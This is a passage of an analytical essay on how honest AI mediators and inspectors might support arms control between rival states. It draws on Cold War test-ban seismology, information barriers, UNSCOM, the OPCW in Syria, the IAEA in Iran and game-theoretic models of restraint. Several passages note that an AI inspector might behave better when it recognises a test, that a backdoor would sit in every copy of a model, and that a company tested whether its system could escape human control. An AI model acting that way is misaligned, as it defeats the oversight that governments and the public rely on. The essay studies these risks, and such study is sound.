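Both summaries are accurate, but someone who heard only one summary would probably reach the wrong conclusion about which navy's record was worse, or at least a much too confident one. Checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

A requirement not to mislead forbids a mediator from choosing facts to help one side, but the mediator could still make an honest mistake about which facts matter. If it learned from thousands of accident reports that count accidents and ignore hours of use, it might treat the first summary as the natural one. Word choice can have a similar effect. Calling A's offer a "contribution" and B's a "concession" makes B appear to be giving in.

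Rivals can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on which facts every summary must include, such as the hours of use, the number of accidents and the time taken to report each accident. Each side could also add facts it thinks are missing. The mediator would then send both sides the same summary, so neither received a version written to persuade it.

The private conversations are harder to protect from bias. The mediator might press B to compromise while accepting A's first answer, and B could not tell, because it sees only its own conversation. If B could read A's conversation, A would tell the mediator much less. An independent auditor could compare the two conversations inside the enclave and report only whether the mediator had pressed both sides equally hard, but the rivals would first have to agree on what counts as equal pressure.

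## Neutral technical bodies in arms control

Rivals have needed neutral intermediaries before, and they used human experts and instruments far simpler than a language model. The longest attempt concerned nuclear tests, where the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on how to tell whether a tremor under Soviet territory was an earthquake or a bomb.

### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect, but a deep underground test could be detected only by its seismic waves. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test-ban treaty) by Richards and Zavales (1996), the scientists had data from just one such test. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts around the world. Even with these posts, they expected that inspectors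 would have to visit the sites of 20 to 100 tremors a year, because nobody could tell these from a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

The consensus lasted a few months. After further tests in Nevada, an American seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 such ambiguous earthquakes a year. Soviet delegates refused to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the agreed type of seismometer. In 1960 an American physicist rejected a Soviet report on the strength of a large chemical explosion because it lacked supporting details. The report was roughly right, and by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number of ambiguous earthquakes was close to zero. But each side had made its measurements alone, so the other could always find a reason to dismiss them.

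The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about how many sites inspectors could visit. In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect about 30 per cent of ambiguous events. By late 1962 they were asking for 20 per cent, as their negotiator Arthur Dean explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). That meant 12 inspections a year if Soviet scientists were right that there were 60 such events, and 20 if there were 100. Dean then lowered the request to between eight and ten because the science had improved. The Soviet deputy foreign minister refused to tie the number to seismic data and read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed two or three. He later claimed that Dean had offered three, which Dean denied. In February 1963 the United States lowered its request to seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, and the Soviet Union still refused.

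Suppose that the Soviet Union hid one test a year among its ambiguous events, and that inspectors chose at random which events to visit. Their chance of visiting the right one would be:

| Ambiguous events a year | With three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 12 | 25 per cent | 58 per cent |

By August 1962 American research had cut the estimate for larger events to between 10 and 15 a year. Seismologists could therefore tell the two governments that their situation was closer to the bottom row than the top one. But seismology could not settle whether a 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat was enough, because that depended on how much an undetected test would matter and how much the inspectors might learn by spying.

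In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' territory. They went on testing underground. Within a few years, seismologists had found a reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes. When the two send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. Governments still took until 1996 to agree on a comprehensive ban, so the science had not been the only obstacle.

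The experts also made a mistake that matters for any limit on AI. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It actually corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site, where the rock carried seismic waves better. The limit would have unintentionally restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States. A cap on computing power could be just as uneven if one rival gets more capability out of each chip.

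### Twenty years of joint measurements

In 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left another expert meeting in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything. In July 1976, as Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story*, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral countries, and Console was a member for Italy. The group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

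The group began with what each country would report. Every station would send a few numbers about each signal, such as when it arrived and how strong it was, and all participants would receive them. Anyone who found an event suspicious could then ask for the full recording. The experts tried this out on real earthquakes in three large tests:

- **1984.** Stations sent mainly the short reports, over the links that weather services use.
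- **1991.** They also sent full recordings. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data.
- **1995 to 2000.** More than 50 countries supplied stations, data or staff for a single prototype centre in Arlington, whose bulletins covered 99,212 events.

The 1991 arrangement removed the problem of 1959 by letting Soviet and American analysts work through the same recordings on their own computers, so neither had to accept the other's measurements. The group also worked by consensus. Its members unanimously adopted the *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*, which the chairman submitted in 1984. Requiring consensus must have slowed the work, but it also made it hard for a government to disown the results later.

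For part of the Cold War, the group was the only continuing multilateral discussion of disarmament, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) by VERTIC, a British organisation that studies verification. VERTIC concludes from this that experts can do useful preparatory work before governments have agreed to negotiate. The group probably made the treaty easier to conclude, but it's hard to argue that it caused the treaty. Its members worked for almost 18 years before the conference opened formal negotiations in January 1994, and the Cold War had to end first. The group's third test was partly meant to give the negotiators up-to-date technical information, according to *Norway's NDC* (1996), a report from the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR.

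The prototype's software went to a permanent centre in Vienna, which now collects data from a worldwide network. The treaty is still not in force, because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it, but the network operates anyway. When North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, more than 20 seismic stations in the unfinished network recorded the explosion, although it was smaller than one kiloton.

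The Vienna centre sends its members data and analysis, and screens out events that look natural. It does not declare that a state has tested a bomb, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. The negotiators adopted this vote in place of a quota, having never settled on a number of inspections between three and seven.

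### Who inspects whom

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, had no neutral inspectors. For 13 years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for Washington, so Washington had little reason to doubt them. Moscow tolerated them partly because it had its own inspectors in Utah.

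A standing body employs inspectors on behalf of all its members, including the accuser and the accused. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors in The Hague.

Researchers at Uppsala University have built a database of arms-control agreements since 1817, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes. In April 2026 several teams spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, classified 99 verification mechanisms by who does the checking:

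| | Two-party agreements | Agreements among more parties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| The parties inspect each other | 95 per cent | 53 per cent |
| A body that the treaty created | 5 per cent, together with existing bodies | 26 per cent |
| An existing outside body | See above | 21 per cent |

Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements behind these figures, while Leklem and Maheshwari count 33. The difference doesn't affect the table, because both teams use the same 99 mechanisms and get the same shares. But the table counts mechanisms that treaties provide for, so a provision that nobody ever used counts as much as 13 years of monitoring at Votkinsk.

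Verification described as "independent" may not involve a neutral body. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines verified compliance as checking by an independent body, and finds 17 new agreements with such verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Yet its examples include the INF Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under which the rivals inspected each other.

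These treaties also had some of the most thorough verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on such things as how much inspectors could see and whether a party could delay them. START scored 59 and the INF Treaty 54, compared with 49 for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose. The paper attributes the high scores to symmetry between the superpowers, which both had the motive and means to demand strict checks.

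Two AI powers would therefore probably begin by inspecting each other, perhaps each using its own AI system. A standing body becomes more useful when one side accuses the other, because other countries have little reason to take the accuser's word. Standing bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violator.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, but no state has ever done so. Leklem and Maheshwari argue that challenges go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector, so they propose letting unusual patterns in computing data trigger inspections automatically. Governments would then not have to accuse anyone, but inspectors would be sent to many innocent sites unless false alarms were rare.

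### A green light or a red light

Warhead inspectors face the same secrecy problem that an AI inspector would. Radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a detailed reading would also reveal something about the design. An information barrier is a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector. It compares the full reading with limits both sides have agreed on and turns on a green or red light.

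From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The system would show a green light if a container held plutonium, the plutonium was weapons-grade, and there was more than an agreed amount of it. A plain lump of plutonium that met these conditions would pass too, so inspectors would also need evidence that the container came from a dismantled weapon, such as unbroken seals.

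The warhead's owner feared that the computer would store or transmit the secret reading, while the inspectors feared that it would show a green light whatever it measured. If the inspectors brought the computer, the owner would not let them take it home, so they could never check whether someone had tampered with it on site. If the owner supplied it, the inspectors could not be sure what was inside. The United States and Russia never agreed on a processor that both would trust, and the Trilateral Initiative ended without putting its system to use.

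Britain and Norway began work on the same problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally show it how a warhead is designed. In a 2009 trial they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and a British team played the inspectors. Engineers from both countries designed the information barrier together, which showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could build one that both understood. But the two are close allies and no real warhead was involved, so the trial is little evidence of whether enemies would trust the result.

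One safeguard against a rigged inspection device is to make several copies and choose one at random. Suppose the warhead's owner supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one to use on the warhead and take the other nine apart. If the owner has rigged one device, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will use it. If the owner has rigged two or more, the inspectors will open at least one of them. They still have to recognise the tampering, and researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without changing its visible layout. A group at Princeton therefore built an information barrier around a processor design from 1975, reasoning that nobody making chips then would have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection.

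Rivals can't use either trick on a large language model. Picking a copy at random protects against one rigged copy, but a backdoor in the model would be in every copy. No processor from the 1970s could run the model, either. Rivals could still use old or simple hardware for the filter that decides which words leave the sealed machine. Both sides could then understand the filter completely, even if neither fully understood the model.

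### Iraq, Syria and Iran

A technical body can lose its neutrality without reporting anything false. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq, borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's access to eavesdrop on Iraqi forces, partly through equipment hidden in the commission's monitoring system. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its years-old accusation that the inspectors were spying. The inspectors had left shortly before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned. Its successor put inspectors on the United Nations payroll. An honest AI inspector could be discredited in the same way if one side tapped the machine it ran on.

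The OPCW's problem in Syria was a disagreement among its own staff. In March 2019 a fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma a year earlier. Two months later, someone leaked an assessment by an OPCW inspector who thought the two gas cylinders found there had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Russia and Syria presented the leak as proof of a cover-up. The OPCW replied that the inspector had not seen all the evidence. In 2023 a second OPCW team, assigned to identify those responsible, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia rejected this finding too.

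The later investigation was much more thorough, and its conclusion seems better supported than the leaked assessment. But the OPCW helped its critics by letting the public learn of the disagreement from a leak.

With Iran, the problem was how governments responded to the inspectors' reports. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board of 35 governments voted that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack. Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Many people confused that question with the one the board had voted on.

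Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025. A deal to resume inspections followed in September but collapsed in November. By then the agency could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began new strikes on Iran. A government that feels betrayed by an inspector can refuse further access, leaving its rivals to guess what it is doing.

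### What AI inspectors could borrow

Daley recommends joint tests of AI monitoring before governments commit themselves to a treaty's terms. Daley suggests short cycles of testing that might start with unofficial exercises or with parallel ones in each country. For example, two governments could give their own AI inspectors the same invented decision log, in which a third country has planted violations, and compare how many each inspector found and what information each revealed. Early testing matters because results favour neither side until the governments have taken positions. By 1959 every new seismic measurement helped one side's case, so the other side had a reason to attack it.

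The rivals should ask the inspector a narrow question and leave the verdict to people, as the test-ban treaty does. A narrow question lets others check what the inspector found, though it won't stop governments from exaggerating the answer, as they did with Iran.

People from both rivals and from other countries should run the system together. UNSCOM shows that a mixed staff is not enough if governments still pay their own people and have access to the equipment. The inspectorate should employ its staff directly, and nobody should be able to install or change anything without someone from the other side present.

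The accused side also needs a chance to answer before a finding is published. A working group in the test-ban talks set a good example. When its members could not agree on the seismic data in 1959, they published what they agreed on in one annex and the Soviet, British and American views in three others. So that governments at least know what they disagree about, an AI inspectorate could likewise publish the accused government's explanation, any dissent among its own staff, and any disagreement between the models that read the records.

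### Where the comparison fails

The Group of Scientific Experts had twenty years to do its work, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods. Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection rules still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months. The inspectorate would also struggle to hire people who could keep its methods current, since international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of its experts would probably come from the companies they inspect, or hope to work there later.

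AI is also harder to count than missiles. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that international inspectors visit data centres to count chips and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like START. But these inspections would cover only the hardware, which is the part of AI most like a missile.

A seismometer can be faulty or badly placed, but it can't recognise a test and behave better than usual, as an AI inspector might. The inspector is also a product of the technology that the rivals are competing over, so helping each other to improve it could speed up the race. The test-ban talks had a mild version of this problem. When the United States planned small nuclear explosions for seismic research, the Soviet Union objected that the Americans might use them to develop weapons, and the Pentagon did plan to study weapons effects at the same time.

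The most important difference is that seismic waves cross borders and no government can stop them. In 1963 each superpower could already learn something about the other's underground tests from stations outside that country. Software that lets a ship fire without an officer's approval may produce no signal abroad that distinguishes it from software that requires approval. Rivals who agree to keep humans in control would therefore have to rely on each other's cooperation for most of their evidence from the start.

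## When rivals do and do not share an interest in restraint

A government will help inspectors only if it wants the agreement they are meant to protect. Whether it wants the agreement depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, it races alone, or it holds back alone. The table shows three ways a government might score these outcomes, with higher scores for better ones. In each case, both rivals score them the same way.

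| | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| No shared interest | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

In the assurance game, neither navy wants to cheat a rival that keeps its officers in place, because racing alone brings 3 and mutual restraint brings 4. Each fears holding back alone, which brings 0. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A should hold back if p is at least two thirds. At 60 per cent, racing is slightly better (2.6 against 2.4). If a clean report from a trusted inspector raises A's estimate to 80 per cent, holding back is better (3.2 against 2.8). Honest AI can therefore change what a government does in this game just by informing it.

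B can't achieve this with a promise. If B plans to race, it gets 3 if A holds back and 2 if A races, so B would promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

Two governments that both want restraint can still race. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever A does. A can then be at most 60 per cent sure that B will hold back. If A needs to be surer than that, it races, and B may reason the same way about A. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as warning that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety "will understandably assume the worst". Reassuring A in private isn't enough, because A should still race if it thinks B doubts A. Both need to see the same evidence and know that the other has seen it.

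In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So no report about B, however accurate, gives A a reason to hold back. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, so they have a reason to make an agreement, but the penalty for cheating has to be larger than the gain of 1 from cheating.

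When both sides prefer the race, an honest mediator should report that it has found no deal. Daley similarly says that inspection can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

### How a forecast can put rivals in a different game

The numbers in the table reflect each government's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. Suppose two governments see no shared interest in restraint because they have ignored the chance that rushed software starts a ruinous war. Let r be the chance that racing, by one side or both, leads to such a war and leaves each with 0. Racing together is then worth 5(1 − r) and racing alone is worth 6(1 − r), while mutual restraint is still worth 4.

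| Chance of ruin | Both race | Racing alone | The game they are really in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.5 | 5.4 | No shared interest |
| 25 per cent | 3.75 | 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 per cent | 3 | 3.6 | Assurance game |

Rivals share an interest in restraint once the risk passes 20 per cent, and they no longer want to cheat once it passes one third. A forecaster that both believed could therefore give them a reason to negotiate, which no inspector could do. But even at 40 per cent, each would have to be about 88 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If they feared a 40 per cent risk and an honest forecaster put it at 10 per cent, they would lose interest in a deal.

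Leaders may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, Fearon argues that such AI would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, or safely invade one even with a huge economic and military lead. If he is right, a government hoping for dominance would gain less from racing alone than it expects. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe the technology can do, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is impossible. Correcting that belief would be valuable, but no forecaster has a track record on claims of this kind.

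### What Washington and Beijing say they want

In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). He also told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Taken literally, these statements mean that his government sees no shared interest in restraint. But in the same week his Treasury secretary, Bessent, proposed the channel for AI incidents, and in November Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

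Bessent's explanation of the November understanding helps reconcile the two positions. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that having a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne). A government may see no shared interest in slowing development and still be in an assurance game over whether humans or AI launch attacks. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. That order makes sense if few governments expect to gain much from being the only one to allow such use.

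Xi has spoken more warmly about limits. In July he called for AI to remain under human control, but he also objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. American export controls on chips have encouraged this fear. Thorbecke writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss talk of human extinction as American fearmongering, yet a policy framework Beijing released in September lists loss of control among the risks of AI.

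Chinese companies have also begun to act. According to Thorbecke, developers published safety reports with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published outside evaluations of its latest model, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to test whether one of its systems could escape human control. Such tests can embarrass the company that orders them, so they are better evidence of concern than speeches. They don't show that the Chinese government would accept limits on what it delegates.

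Sceptics in each country see the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits because it knows it is behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators say Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the upper hand. This suspicion makes it risky for either government to propose restraint first.

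Dodge and Hochberg have a stronger argument, that a treaty would bind only one side. American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. In terms of the games, only China would be free to race alone. They point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet record on arms control. They also think inspection is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. They want the United States instead to move as fast as it can and deny China the chips and manufacturing tools it needs.

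Dodge and Hochberg are right that the two legal systems differ, and that an inspector would have to look for orders that never appear in a Chinese statute. But they treat Chinese cheating as certain on the evidence of trade disputes and other countries' treaties, which can't establish that. Their pessimism about monitoring is also hard to reconcile with their plan, since a government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China should be able to count some of them for a treaty. They do admit that smugglers and cloud services already get around the controls. Their conclusion doesn't depend on certainty, though, because in the assurance game above, an American government should race if it thinks the chance of Chinese cheating is more than one third.

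Other analysts start from the dangers the two countries share. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks*, a podcast with Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, lists cyberattacks, biological threats, unintended escalation and the loss of human control over critical decisions. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest here without trusting China or slowing its own development. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that ambitious cooperation is hard because both have also said how much AI matters to their competition.

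Public statements alone can't show which of these analysts is right, because a government that planned to race would also praise human control. Each government's response to a specific request, such as the other's request to watch a drill, would be better evidence.

### Whether people should hand over decisions at all

A government might also prefer mutual delegation because it thinks AI decides better than people do. In November 2026, the leaders of American AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

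The argument became public with an Axios report, Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to AI systems. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once software has been shown to kill fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human drivers causes more deaths. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases."

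Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

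Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" to position themselves commercially and politically while changing little about what they build. It is reasonable to ask of every company, including Anthropic, whether such language has changed what it builds. Altman could point out that OpenAI had slowed its development before, and he told the Security Council that it would do so again.

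Amodei's distinction is useful, but many cases fall between its two sides. An officer's review of a target is part of a task, and it is also a decision about who dies. If software does ten thousand such reviews a year, it has taken over a large part of how a state uses force, even though nobody decided that AI should govern.

The reason people favour delegation matters for a restraint agreement. Amodei has also said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. This is competitive delegation, and a reliable promise from the adversaries not to deploy such weapons would remove the reason for it. The argument about cars doesn't depend on what rivals do. An honest forecaster could help settle whether software makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, but not whether people should keep the final say when they decide worse. Amodei himself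 has said there will be many cases in which they should.

Several of these leaders describe the pace of development as something close to an assurance game. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Others see no need for restraint. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, dismissed the warnings.

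### Why the side that is ahead may refuse

So far both rivals have had the same numbers, but a leader and a follower may have different incentives. Daley thinks two countries would both want early warning of each other's large training runs if they expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and scrambling to respond to a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help. If a big enough lead lasts, the warning mainly helps the follower catch up, so the leader has no reason to give it.

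Suppose mutual warning gains the leader 1 point by preventing nasty surprises, but loses it 5 points if its lead would otherwise have lasted. The leader should sign a warning agreement only if it thinks the chance of a lasting lead is below 20 per cent. An honest forecast could move its estimate above or below that threshold.

The follower may be able to change the leader's mind by offering better terms. If the leader gets 5 from racing and 4 from equal restraint, it will refuse equal restraint. But if the follower gets only 1 from racing and 4 from equal restraint, it could offer a concession worth 2, perhaps a lower limit on its own chips. The leader would then get 6 and the follower 2, so both would do better than by racing.

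In the real talks, the follower was asking for concessions instead of offering them. According to Roytburg, looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests in September. Thorbecke argues that nobody should trade chip access or tariffs for promises about AI safety, because the risks cross borders. Her worry is sensible, since a quarrel over tariffs could end a safety agreement tied to them. But keeping the issues apart also removes some ways to compensate a leader that would otherwise refuse an agreement.

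### Whose interests the agreement would serve

These numbers represent what the negotiators want, and their publics may want something else. Humans would still be in control even if only a president or the leaders of a ruling party could refuse or reverse a decision. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has little reason to let machines operate without control if they threaten the party's hold on power. This is a good reason to think Chinese leaders mean what they say about control, but it should not reassure Chinese citizens, because the same leaders could keep firm control of AI and use it to rely less on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

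Democracies have a version of this problem. Fortune (2026) describes the fear of "industrial capture", in which a few companies working closely with governments control powerful AI, and that AI's safety depends on the rivalries of the people in charge. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies can most easily provide the testing and verification that AI executives asked the Security Council for.

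Countries outside the deal could lose as well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. This would help inspectors tell the two apart, which is one of the hardest problems in inspection. But Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join partly to earn higher prices from governments and to avoid being shut out of profitable markets, so the arrangement works by making exclusion costly. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

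Better coordination could increase delegation. In the assurance game, a mutual race is worth only 2 to each government, partly because two automatic fleets might fire on each other by mistake. Suppose an AI mediator proposes that each fleet's software recognise the other's ships and hold its fire. This would remove most of that danger, and both governments would save the cost of the officers. If mutual delegation is now worth 5 to each government, both will prefer it to mutual restraint, which is worth 4.

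The mediator would have done its job honestly, because it found terms that both governments liked. But the crew of another country's fishing boat would still face weapons that nobody reviews, and neither navy would have an officer who could refuse an unlawful order. Citizens who valued restraint at 4 might value this deal at 1. A parliament could ask an honest forecaster how the deal would affect everyone who had no part in negotiating it, but only if the governments let the parliament see the terms.

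## Agreements that can be verified but not enforced

Suppose both navies want restraint and an honest inspector watches both fleets. If it reports that navy A has switched to automatic fire, navy B knows the report is true but still has to decide how to respond.

The American strategist Fred Iklé thought governments paid too little attention to how they would respond after detecting a violation. He set out the problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and again in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", when most of the debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his main point, that even a high chance of detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

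Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative response puts the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement, as when B lets its own software fire at once. Iklé thought this would deter few cheats, because a cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if somebody does. A punitive response is meant to leave the cheat weaker than if it had kept its word. For example, B might build a larger fleet than it had ever planned. But B would have to pay for the ships and live with a more dangerous competition, and A may doubt that B will do either.

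Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. He also thought an injured government might leave a violation unpunished to protect policies that mattered more to it.

### What governments did after detection

In April 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea had broken its agreement on nuclear inspections. The UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its plan to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no penalty. The next year North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two power reactors. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions played an important part in this result, according to Roberts. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until October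 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its forces were still using chemical weapons. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in the UN Security Council in February 2017, and that November Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote in 2021.

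With the INF Treaty, the injured side did respond, but its response ended the agreement. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Both sides were then free to build the missiles the treaty had banned. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

Roberts explains why other countries often fail to help enforce an agreement. A violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's bomb programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Governments also doubted American evidence after Washington failed to convince them that the Soviet Union was behind chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. An AI inspector that many countries trusted could remove some of that doubt.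 But Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to take on the burden of responding, and better evidence won't make them more willing to act.

### How an agreement can hold without a world government

Rivals can still enforce an agreement by retaliating against each other. Suppose the scores in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are monthly, so each side gets 4 when both show restraint, 5 when it cheats unnoticed and 2 when both race. If the rivals expect to face each other for years, a side considering cheating has to weigh the extra 1 a month against what it will lose once the other side finds out.

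Let d be the weight that a government gives to next month compared with this month. If d is 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today. The weight is lower for leaders who are impatient, or who think they may soon lose office. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4/(1 − d)

Now suppose that A cheats, and that B finds out and starts racing after k months. A gets 5 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, which is worth

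[5(1 − dᵏ) + 2dᵏ]/(1 − d)

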